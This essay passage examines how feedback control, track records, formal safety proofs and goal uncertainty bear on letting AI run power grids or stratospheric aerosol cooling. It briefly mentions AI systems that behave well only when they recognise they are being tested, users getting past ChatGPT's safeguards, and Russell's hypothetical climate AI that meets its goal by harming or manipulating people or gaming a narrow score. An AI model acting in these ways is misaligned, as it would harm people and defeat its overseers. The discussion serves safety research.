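Suppose an operator orders enough aerosol to reflect 3.7 W/m² of sunlight, but the particles are 30% weaker than assumed and reflect only 2.6 W/m². At 1.2 W/m² per kelvin, the missing 1.1 W/m² leaves about 0.9 K of warming for as long as the operator sticks to the plan.

The operator could order extra cooling in proportion to the remaining warming, say 2 W/m² for each kelvin. That would reduce the warming but not eliminate it, because the extra cooling shrinks as the warming does. The temperature would settle about 0.4 K too high.

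The solution is to keep adding up the error. Each year the operator measures the remaining warming and adds 1 W/m² per kelvin to the standing order, keeping what earlier years added. For simplicity, the temperature in the table settles fully within each year.

| Year | Cooling ordered (W/m²) | Cooling delivered (W/m²) | Warming left (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 2.59 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 3.24 | 0.39 |
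| 3 | 5.01 | 3.51 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 5.17 | 3.62 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5.24 | 3.67 | 0.03 |

The order stops changing only when the error reaches zero. Nobody has to discover that the particles were weak, or why.

Practical controllers combine these methods. MacMartin and Kravitz (2018), in *The Engineering of Climate Engineering*, write the rule for year k as

u(k) = û(k) + K_P × e(k) + K_I × Σⱼ e(j),

where u is the cooling ordered, û is the best advance estimate of what the climate will need, e is the measured temperature minus the target, and the sum runs over every year so far. The constants K_P and K_I, known as gains, set how strongly the controller reacts.

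High gains are risky because the correction can overshoot. If the operator in the example added 3 W/m² per kelvin each year, 0.9 K of warming would turn into 0.7 K of excess cooling, and then into 0.5 K of warming. At 4 W/m² per kelvin, the swings would grow. MacMartin and colleagues compare this to impatiently turning the taps of an unfamiliar shower, where the water takes a moment to respond.

The real climate responds slowly, and its temperature varies naturally from year to year, so a controller will react to some changes that would have gone away by themselves. A controller that damps slow variations must also amplify some faster ones, which control theory calls the waterbed effect, and delay makes the amplification worse. MacMartin and colleagues calculated that to keep the amplification below 20%, a controller that makes decisions every year must take at least 3.4 years to close most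 of a temperature gap, and one that makes them every two years must take at least 6.3. They then tested four controllers in a full climate model. All four brought the global temperature back to its 2020 level, but the one with high gains and decisions every two years left it swinging above and below that level.

These results support measuring and correcting, but they give little support to using an AI. The controller is one line of arithmetic that anyone can read, and the climate responds slowly, which limits the benefit of faster decisions. A committee could apply the rule if its members could agree once a year.

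The case for measurement is also strong beyond aerosols. Cavraro (2024), in *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications*, looked at the large models that governments use to plan emissions cuts. Given the same middle-of-the-road scenario, three of them produced energy mixes with 235, 431 and 510 exajoules of coal. Cavraro attributes the differences to planning from models alone, which makes the results very sensitive to each model's errors. He proposes using feedback for carbon taxes and tree planting too, adjusting them every few months or years as measurements come in.

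### Aerosol control in climate simulations

Success in the model used to design a controller is weak evidence that the controller works. Researchers therefore designed a control rule with one climate model and tested it in another, where they had done no preparatory runs. MacMartin and Kravitz report that feedback held the target temperature in this blind test even when the designers' estimate of the model's sensitivity to sunlight, relative to carbon dioxide, was wrong by 50%. A cooling schedule worked out in advance did worse.

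That test dimmed the simulated Sun directly. Aerosols are harder to control because winds move them, and at high doses they clump into larger particles that reflect less light and fall sooner. In *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues used a model that includes these effects. Their controller injected sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles, at 30° and 15° north and south of the equator, and adjusted the amount at each of the four latitudes once a year.

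The controller had three targets, all set at 2020 levels: the average global temperature, the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. Earlier simulations had shown that the average wasn't enough, because cooling the whole planet evenly tends to leave the poles too warm, and cooling one hemisphere more than the other can shift tropical rainfall.

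The simulation ran from 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions, which would otherwise have warmed the planet by about 0.06 K a year. Typical errors (root-mean-square) were 0.19 K for the global average, 0.06 K for the difference between hemispheres and 0.04 K for the difference between equator and poles. The team's advance estimate of the doses was wrong, and feedback corrected for the error. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues report in *Holistic Assessment of SO2 Injections Using CESM1(WACCM)* that the researchers later ran the same controller another 20 times so that others could study regional effects and extreme weather.

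Meeting the targets had side effects. In the last year, the controller ordered 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The resulting haze was, on average, more than twice as thick as the peak haze after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Because the targets were yearly averages, summers were too cool and winters too warm. Global rainfall also dropped below its 2020 level. Kravitz and colleagues hadn't yet repeated the test in a second model because very few models could represent the aerosols well enough.

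*G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur* (Lee, Visioni and colleagues, 2026) compared four climate models that used yearly feedback to hold warming near 1.5°C under moderate emissions. All four stayed close to their targets. Over the last two decades of the experiment they needed an average of 12.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Each million tonnes a year gave about 0.11°C of cooling, with little difference between the models.

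Lee and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this agreement. Two of the models produced more haze per tonne but less cooling from that haze, while the other two did the reverse, so the similar totals may be partly a coincidence. The models also represent aerosols in similar ways and rely on data from the same volcanic eruptions. They may therefore share errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence, as it would for AI models trained on the same internet text.

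Other choices depend heavily on the climate model. Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, found that injections were needed mainly at low latitudes in one model and mainly at high latitudes in the other. They expect a real deployment to reduce this uncertainty, as supporters of feedback would hope, but some of the evidence would then arrive only after deployment had begun.

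Computational reliabilism is of limited help in such a case. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that climate science has too little data for thorough validation, so judgements of reliability have to depend more on expert knowledge. They also call expert knowledge, taken alone, a rather weak source of reliability. The aerosol system, which has the highest stakes, would therefore depend most on one of the weaker kinds of evidence.

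### Data-centre cooling and weather forecasting

Machines have built up real records elsewhere. In 2016 Google reported that following an AI system's recommendations had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Operators still had to apply each recommendation by hand, which they found took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the AI make the changes itself.

Every five minutes, the new version read thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the most efficient combination that met the safety constraints. It discarded options whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions against the operators' limits before carrying them out. If the AI failed or staff stepped in, the ordinary automatic controls took over.

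Google reported savings of about 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, as the system gathered more data. The system could probably have saved more, but the operators deliberately kept its limits narrow. Google measured these savings itself, and the 30% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%. Even so, this is good evidence about a job with a clear measure of success, quick feedback and a working substitute on site.

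Weather forecasting has a more public record. In 2023, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began publishing experimental forecasts from a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Its established model, which uses physical equations to calculate how the air moves, continued to produce the official forecasts. Staff could score both models every day against the weather that followed across the globe.

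ECMWF put AIFS into regular service in February 2025. It reported that the learned model beat the physical one on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 it added a version that produces a set of forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF kept the physical model running alongside AIFS, which took its estimate of the current weather from the physical system.

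AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, is probably the best example of an opaque model being trusted with serious work because of its record. Nobody had to explain how the network represents a storm, because thousands of its forecasts could be checked within days. But forecasts don't change the weather, so ECMWF could run AIFS beside its official model for more than a year without any bad forecasts doing damage. A grid company can test an AI's proposed schedules this way only in part, because it has to simulate what would have happened if dispatchers had followed them. Plans to cool the climate with aerosols can't be tested this way outside a climate model.

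### Conditions outside the record

The main objection to this view is that a record covers only the conditions a system has met. A dispatch agent might run the grid perfectly through five mild winters and then face a long, windless freeze unlike anything in its record. Even a long run without failures is weak evidence of how a system would handle a once-in-a-century event.

This matters more for a trained model than for a simple formula. MacMartin and colleagues could calculate in advance which gains would make the temperature swing, and the full climate model behaved much as they had predicted. Engineers usually have no such calculation for a large trained model, so they have to rely more on its record.

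Feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared, so it doesn't remove the problem. In the worked example, people still had to live through the first year's 0.9 K. That may be tolerable for a temperature that can be corrected over several years. The grid agent with a carbon cap could use the same method in spring, comparing its emissions with the plan each month and tightening its schedules. By 20 December it would have only eleven days left to make corrections, and it would get no second attempt after a cascading blackout.

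Defenders of the view reply that engineers can keep a system within the conditions where it has worked well, by limiting what it may do and switching to something else when conditions become unfamiliar. Google's cooling system used both precautions. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) suggests a similar limit for aerosol cooling, so that the particles change the temperature of the tropical lower stratosphere by no more than 1.5 K. The stratosphere warmed by a comparable amount after the eruptions of Pinatubo and El Chichón, so the limit would keep it near a range that scientists have already observed. Stratospheric temperature also responds within weeks, so it would give an earlier warning than surface temperature.

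The reply is convincing for a data centre, where the operators control most of the conditions and the ordinary controls have a long record of their own. It is weaker for a grid, where the operators can't control the weather. A limit can stop an agent from changing a plant's output too quickly, but in a cold spell the fallback would face the same weather as the agent, perhaps after the agent had already used up the reserves. Conventional dispatch software and experienced staff might manage if the company had kept the staff in practice.

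Aerosol cooling has no fallback with a track record. Stopping would bring back the warming it had masked, and switching to a simpler formula would mean relying on a controller that had worked only in simulations. MacMartin and colleagues suggest that a realistic programme might start with a small test and build up gradually. The record would then grow as the dose increased, though each stage might have to last for years.

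## The view that control needs mathematical guarantees

A controller's record, however long, is weak evidence about how it will behave in conditions that haven't occurred. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed using mathematics to cover those conditions. They argued that, above some level of risk, an AI's developers should have to demonstrate that the chance of serious harm is below a stated limit. People would check what the AI produces, so they wouldn't have to understand how it works or decide whether it means well.

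Dalrymple and colleagues think tests can't guarantee that an AI is safe. A test can reveal a dangerous failure, but passing it doesn't rule out others. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. Better materials presumably helped too, but engineers now calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it.

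The proposal depends on some answers being much easier to check than to find. A sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and the check works even if the solver is dishonest. Similarly, if an AI could supply a proof that its plan for the grid was safe, engineers could check the proof without having to trust the AI.

### The world model, the specification and the verifier

A guarantee of this kind needs three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions would change the physical system. The specification states the requirements in terms the world model can express. The verifier is a procedure that, assuming the world model is right, either proves that the AI's actions meet the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

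| Part | For a grid dispatch agent | For aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for power flow, the limits of every plant and line, and the range of weather and demand to allow for | A climate model, with the range of responses that the evidence leaves open |
| Specification | Frequency and line loads stay within limits, and emissions stay under the cap | Temperature and rainfall in each region stay within agreed ranges |
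| Verifier | Shows that the chance of breaking a limit this year is below, say, 1% | Shows the same for several decades |

Without a world model, a verifier could only check how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. It could confirm that the AI never orders a plant to exceed its rated capacity, but it couldn't work out whether a permitted order would overload a line 200 kilometres away.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. A world model can be a trained simulator that nobody understands (level 1), a model that human experts have fully audited (level 3), or one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics (level 4). Verifiers range from improvised testing (level 1) to proofs short enough for a person to read (level 10), and Dalrymple and colleagues consider the guarantee strong only at levels 8 to 10. One system can combine several grades, with a rigorous model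 of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

Because people are hard to model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The proof then has to hold for every item on the list. For a grid, that might mean allowing for every household turning its heating up in the same five minutes. This makes the guarantee safer but the grid more expensive to run, since the agent must keep enough power in reserve for behaviour that will probably never happen.

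Their examples include a "climate agent" that would design geoengineering schemes and prove that they would stabilise the climate without harming the ecosystem. The example is only a few lines long and doesn't define a stable climate or a healthy ecosystem precisely enough for a verifier to use, so it is better read as a long-term ambition than as a design.

### How a certificate works

A certificate is a mathematical object that guarantees a property of a system and is much easier to check than to find. The barrier certificate is the kind most relevant to control. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) gives a version with a short proof. The proof is based on an inequality that *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces to work by Kushner in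 1967.

Suppose a controller adjusts the grid every four seconds, and let x(k) be the state of the grid after k adjustments. The certificate is a function B that gives every possible state a danger score. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The score is never negative.
2. The score is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state, the score rises on average by no more than a small fixed amount c in one step.

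In symbols, the last condition is

E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k)] ≤ B(x(k)) + c,

where E means the average over everything that chance might do in the next four seconds. If all three conditions hold, then

P(the grid reaches an unsafe state within N steps) ≤ B(start) + cN.

To see why, imagine running the same grid a million times from the same starting state, with each run's score frozen once it enters an unsafe state. The average score starts at B(start) and rises by at most c per step. Each frozen run has a score of at least 1 and the others have scores of at least 0, so if 10% of the runs were frozen, the average would be at least 0.1. The share of runs that became unsafe therefore can't be larger than the average score, which is at most B(start) + cN after N steps.

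A year contains 31,536,000 seconds, or 7,884,000 steps of four seconds. If B(start) is 0.001 and c is 10⁻⁹, the chance of reaching an unsafe state during the year is at most

0.001 + 10⁻⁹ × 7,884,000 ≈ 0.0089,

or about 0.9%. The limit keeps growing with time, and over ten years it would be about 8%. The true risk could be far smaller, because this method only puts a ceiling on it.

The ceiling on risk depends heavily on the choice of B. In a toy grid, the only variable is x, the gap in hertz between the grid's frequency and the 50 hertz it should have, and a gap of 0.5 hertz counts as unsafe. Every four seconds the controller halves the gap, and random disturbances then shift it by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 hertz. An obvious danger score is (x/0.5)². It satisfies the conditions with c = 0.0004, but even if the gap starts at zero, the ceiling reaches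 100% after 2,500 steps, which is less than three hours, and the certificate is then useless. For the same grid and controller, the score (x/0.5)⁸ also satisfies the conditions, with c of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, and puts the risk for a whole year at no more than about 0.01%.

A real grid has thousands of variables, too many for anyone to guess a good score by hand. Computing the exact risk for every combination of their values would also be infeasible, and *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes avoiding that calculation as the main attraction of certificates. Researchers now train neural networks to serve as B. The controller can also be a neural network, as in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), because the third condition concerns only how the controller's actions change the score. But the condition must hold in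 every state, so testing a few million sample states isn't enough, and the check is demanding when both the controller and the score are large networks.

### The gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme based on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's director, set out a plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only in ways that have been verified against an agreed model and specification.

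Powerful AI models would do most of the work of building the gatekeeper. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, which teams of people would then audit. Others would search for proofs. Another would be trained as a controller that was easy to verify. A small, formally verified program would accept or reject each proof, so a mistaken or dishonest AI could waste time but couldn't get a false proof accepted.

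The controller can be checked before it is switched on or while it runs. Checking it beforehand means proving that it will behave acceptably in every situation the model allows, which may take an impossible amount of computing. Checking each action as it comes up is easier, but the verifier has to keep pace with the controller. On the example grid, the verifier would have less than four seconds. Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller to take over whenever the verifier couldn't approve the main one. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

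Balancing an electricity grid was one of the first demonstrations he suggested, alongside supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. He wanted problems where scientists already understood the basics, could measure what was going on and had an existing method to beat. The difficulty should come from the large number of components. Power grids fit these criteria well, but aerosol cooling fits them badly because climate models still disagree about how the particles would behave and nobody has measured a deployment.

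Dalrymple also hoped to persuade rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside safeguards of this kind. He thought they might agree if the necessary research took less than 15 years and safeguarded AI delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

### SAGEflex

ARIA's main test of the idea on electricity was SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project on small devices such as batteries, heat pumps and electric cars that ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Researchers have trained many agents to coordinate devices in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the project's leader, Thomas Morstyn, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". According to the university's *SAGEflex*,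 the team planned to create a graded set of test problems and a software platform for training and comparing agents, and to extend the platform to support ARIA's gatekeeper.

The group's own page, *ARIA SAGEflex* (PSAL Oxford), lists two key outputs. The more detailed is a training method, which Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested in *GradMAP* on a simulated local power network with 1,000 homes. Each home had one battery, heat pump or small generator, controlled by its own small neural network. The neural networks used only local information, such as the time, the electricity price and the voltage, and the devices didn't communicate while running. During training, the software solved the equations for power flow across the whole network and penalised every device whose behaviour pushed a voltage outside its limits.

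Training took 15 minutes on one workstation, and the results were good by the usual standards. Over 31 days not used in training, electricity and running costs were about 12% lower than with a naive scheme that left batteries idle and ran generators at full power. On one test day, with devices trained without the voltage penalty, voltage peaked at 8.6% above its nominal level, exceeding the 5% limit. With the penalty, the peak was just under 6%, still over the limit, and the day's costs rose from $4,452 to $4,724.

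The penalty removed most, but not all, of the violation. A gatekeeper would have had to block whatever caused the remaining violation, or prove beforehand that it couldn't happen. Zhou and colleagues measured violations in tests but didn't derive an upper bound on their probability, so *GradMAP* is a useful contribution to the view that a good record is enough. The other output used reinforcement learning to adjust the power of processors in AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford describes it as a demonstration of potential.

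Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) came closer to a gatekeeper in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*. They trained a controller for soft open points, which are electronic devices that shift power between parts of a local network. Before any action takes effect, a physics-based calculation converts it into one that respects the devices' limits, so those limits hold whatever the neural network has learned. A separate module learns to steer the controller away from other unsafe actions, but this protection is less certain. They report that the system was highly competitive with a conventional optimisation program.

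### ARIA's change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme, which was supposed to produce the verified controllers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have turned down all the teams applying. His new candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on.

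A revised plan followed in May 2026, and Ammann gave two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. The pace of AI progress had led ARIA to move the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The plan now puts cybersecurity first, but still includes dispatching energy among many possible applications. It also keeps the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

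By late 2026 the programme had a budget of £59 million, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting proposals only for cybersecurity. Some work on the underlying mathematics continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certificates at the University of Birmingham and on certifying AI agents at Oxford. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Neither of ARIA's reasons was that a gatekeeper had failed in a trial on a grid, so the change isn't much of an argument against the idea. But it leaves the idea untested on power grids. The cancelled work was meant to show, in simulation, a learned controller that had a proven limit on its risk and outperformed ordinary controllers. SAGEflex's two listed outputs don't show this. ARIA's second reason also weakens the political case for gatekeepers, since a company that uses one may now have to compete with others that don't.

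### Proofs and software that nobody has to trust

Checking work without trusting its source already works well in mathematics and software. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that this makes a language model's fabrications harmless, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. During 2026, AI systems used such languages to prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People still have to check that the theorem's statement means what they think it means, but they can leave the steps to the program.

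Mathematical proof is now being applied to software too. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, another company, announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to the headline figure in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), which is more than any team could read, though no team has to. Other companies are doing similar work. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an agent from Harmonic that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, then proved that a faster version gave the same answers as the original.

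Verified software has also survived hostile testing. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which professional attackers spent long periods trying to break into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, but failed to compromise the verified components.

This is directly useful for protecting a power grid's controls, because an intruder who can send false orders to power stations could defeat even an excellent dispatch agent. But a proof that software will carry out its instructions correctly doesn't show that the instructions are good for the grid. Software is also unusually easy to model, since engineers designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the proofs had left out.

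### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a proof about a model of the grid is only as reliable as the model. In the toy grid, disturbances followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 hertz. That is a reasonable description of customers switching things on and off, but it leaves out power stations that fail without warning. Suppose that once a year, on average, such a failure pushes the frequency to the unsafe limit. Then c must be at least 1 in 7,884,000, and the ceiling on the year's risk rises from 0.01% to 100%. The original proof was correct, but it assumed that power stations never break down.

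Grid engineers know that power stations break down and would include that in the model. The danger comes from what they don't know or have recorded wrongly, such as a protective device with the wrong setting. When wrong data distorted ERCOT's prices, a verifier using the same data would have approved the results.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps should succeed in reality with probability at least

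(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This standard is severe when each step lasts four seconds. An error rate of one in a million per step would leave a guarantee of only 0.04% for the year. A 99% guarantee would require ε to be about one in 800 million. The formula is pessimistic, because errors in a model tend to cluster. If the model has the wrong rating for a power line, that rating is wrong all year, but the rest of the model may be sound. Even so, anyone relying on the calculation would need a good reason to believe the value of ε used in it.

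Another reply is that an AI able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This may be true of an AI that sets out to do harm, but an AI could black out a country by mistake without having an accurate model. Engineers also can't inspect a model that exists only inside a neural network.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. Someone who trusts a controller because of its record is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that next winter will resemble previous ones. If that assumption is written into a model, a regulator or a rival company can object that the range of temperatures is too narrow. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, people will be left having to trust the specification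 and the assumptions, and ARIA spends part of its money on tools to help people examine them. A model of a national grid would contain a lot to examine, and its omissions would be harder to spot than its errors.

Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is failing. A monitor compares each new measurement with the values the model allows, and hands over to the backup controller if the measurement falls outside them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can have an expiry date, after which the system moves to a safe mode unless somebody has verified it again. This would give engineers regular chances to correct the model.

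Monitoring suits normal grid operation, where the model makes a prediction every four seconds and the result arrives almost at once. A cascading blackout leaves much less time to react, and the backup has to start from whatever state the grid is already in. For aerosol cooling, the monitor might need years to detect that the model is wrong, and there would then be no safe mode to switch to.

Climate models are also a much less reliable basis for verification than the equations for power flow. The two that Brody and colleagues compared required injections at different latitudes, so a strategy verified with one might fail with the other. Requiring a plan to be safe in both would be an improvement on trusting either alone, but it would still miss any error that the models share.

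Sometimes a correct model will show that no safe action exists. In the December cold spell, the dispatch agent had too little of its carbon budget left to meet demand. A gatekeeper that enforced both the carbon cap and the requirement to meet demand would have rejected every schedule the agent proposed. It should also have rejected some schedules in October, if its model allowed for a cold, windless December. Those early rejections are probably the most valuable thing a gatekeeper could provide for this grid, but they would make electricity more expensive in every year without such a cold spell.

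The guarantee is easiest to get for narrow limits, such as the load on a line or how quickly a plant may change its output, where the physics is well understood and the specification is short. Dalrymple and colleagues expect partial successes like these to come first, and think they would be worth having even if the larger goals aren't met. A limit on emissions is harder to guarantee. If the specification failed to rule out imported coal power, the verifier would approve the imports because they complied with it.

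## The view that the goal must be settled first

A proof that an AI meets its specification is of little use if the specification sets the wrong goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks this is the main danger in giving a capable machine control of anything important. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reports a 2019 radio interview in which Russell imagined a very intelligent climate control system that is instructed to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all human beings.

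Russell argued that even if the system were forbidden to kill anyone, it might convince people to have fewer children, which would lead to the same result more slowly. *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* retells another of his examples, in which a future climate conference asks an AI to deal with the acidification of the oceans. This time the people giving the instructions know the dangers of narrow goals and have tried to allow for them, but the AI finds a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

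Each prohibition rules out one bad plan, and the machine then picks whichever remaining plan scores best. The harm comes from whatever the score leaves out. Suppose a grid agent's score counts fuel costs and emissions but ignores wear on machinery. If starting and stopping a gas plant ten times a day would save one pound, the agent will do it, because a ruined turbine doesn't affect its score. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that a catastrophe of this kind requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't state completely and correctly what they want, not malice or purposes that the machine developed by itself.

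Russell's examples assume a machine with enormous power, and the worry grows as a machine gains more ways to act. A dispatch agent that can only set the output of power stations could not depopulate a country, however badly someone words its goal. Russell accepts a fixed goal where people can state everything that matters within the machine's scope of action. Google's data-centre cooling probably came close to meeting that condition, since its AI could change only a few settings at one site and the engineers knew which temperatures the equipment would tolerate.

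### A machine that stays unsure of the goal

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He includes control theory in this model, so it also covers the rules that hold a simulated climate at a target temperature. His alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. It treats people's choices, requests, commands and even inaction as evidence about what they want.

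The formal version is an assistance game. In the simplest one, a person and a robot try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises these probabilities as it watches and talks to the person.

A dispatch agent that could import coal power in December shows why the uncertainty matters. Say it gives a 70% chance that ministers care only about the country's own emissions, in which case the imports are worth 10 points. It gives a 30% chance that they care about the whole atmosphere, in which case the imports do 20 points of harm. The average value of importing is

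0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1,

so an agent that had to decide alone would import. If it can ask a minister first, it will import only when the answer is yes, which is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,

minus the cost of waiting for an answer. An agent that was certain of its goal would see no point in asking. Russell makes the same point more generally: uncertainty about a goal changes how a machine behaves only if the machine can still learn more about the goal.

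Researchers have proved that in these games, under certain assumptions, having the robot is on average no worse for the person than not having it. They have also proved that a robot that is unsure what the person wants has no incentive to resist being switched off, and that it tends to leave alone anything whose value it doesn't know. This last tendency would be useful in a grid agent, but less useful in a system managing aerosols, because leaving the atmosphere alone would let the warming continue.

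The assumption that the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one brings back part of the original problem. If the dispatch agent's designers never considered that ministers might care about emissions abroad, the agent gives that possibility no weight and doesn't ask about it. Still, a list of possible goals is easier to get right than a single goal, because it can include goals that the designers think unlikely.

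Russell admits to other difficulties. People often act against their own preferences. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. A climate controller making the same mistake would see people burning coal and infer that they wanted a warmer climate. Preferences also change, and an aerosol programme might last long enough to affect people who weren't born when it started. Russell also worries that a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A climate controller could do this by getting people used to hotter summers.

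### How to score a climate

Designers of climate controllers already have to choose a goal. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019) proposed training an AI to plan the injections by trial and error. They were concerned that crude injection schemes could have catastrophic regional consequences and provoke serious conflicts between countries. This kind of training needs a score, so the designers have to decide how to weigh harm in one region against harm in another.

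Suppose one plan leaves two regions exactly on target and a third 2 K too hot, while another leaves all three 0.8 K too hot. The first plan scores better on average error, about 0.67 K against 0.8 K, but the second scores better if plans are judged by their worst-hit region. If the score weights regions by population, the second plan does better when more than 40% of the people live in the third region. Climate scientists can estimate these temperatures, but their estimates don't determine which score is right.

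In *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training in a simplified global climate model. They abruptly doubled the carbon dioxide, from 390 to 780 parts per million, and let a neural network set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes each month. The network began with random doses, and after 34 practice runs of 30 years each, its score had risen from −400 to −99, where zero is a perfect match to the present climate. The best constant, even layer of aerosol scored −124.

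The score combined errors in temperature with errors in rainfall minus evaporation, and measured each error against how far that quantity would have drifted without aerosol. This treats the two quantities as equally important, which a farmer in a dry country might dispute.

The network's strategy changed with the goal. It used a steady dose of aerosol when the task was to keep the climate as it was. To reverse warming that had already happened, it began with about one and a half times the eventual dose and cut back over ten years. Quan and colleagues point out that this gives anyone who starts late a reason to use a great deal of aerosol quickly, before there has been time to test it.

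Quan and colleagues also anticipated that a score penalising every departure from the target would reward the network for suppressing the climate's natural variation, so they scored five-year averages. This mostly worked, although in one task the trained network still damped the variation slightly. The model was simple enough for them to check. Its particles couldn't drift or clump together, and the study didn't compare the network with the feedback rules that other researchers use.

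### Cooling a simulated ocean in five bands

A newer experiment isolates the effect of the goal better, because the researchers changed the goal and kept nearly everything else the same. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the whole sea surface by 4 K in the atmospheric model JAX-GCM, which made the land 3.8 K warmer. An optimisation program could then cool the ocean in five bands, centred on the equator and on 20° and 45° north and south, to return the land to the temperatures of the unwarmed model.

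JAX-GCM can calculate in one pass how a small change to each band would alter the score, but because weather is chaotic, these calculations become unreliable beyond about two weeks. The program therefore solved one short stretch at a time, applied the result and started again from there, choosing new settings every eight simulated days.

Let d be the temperature error at a place on land, averaged over one stretch. Leaving out small penalties for strong or fast-changing cooling, the program tried to minimise

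L = (average of d)² + β × (variance of d across the land).

L depends only on the average land temperature when β = 0 (the average goal), and also on the pattern of temperatures across the land when β = 0.5 (the pattern goal). If half the land is 2 K too hot and the other half 2 K too cold, the average error is zero and the variance is 4, so L is 0 under the average goal and 2 under the pattern goal. If all the land is 1 K too hot, L is 1 under both. The first climate is therefore better under the average goal, even though the temperature is wrong by 2 K everywhere on land instead of 1 K.

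Pursuing the average goal removed 93.2% of the average land warming and pursuing the pattern goal removed 92.3%, but the cooling occurred in different places.

| Centre of band | Cooling under the average goal (K) | Cooling under the pattern goal (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 45° north | 3.69 | 5.42 |
| 20° north | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Equator | 4.38 | 3.19 |
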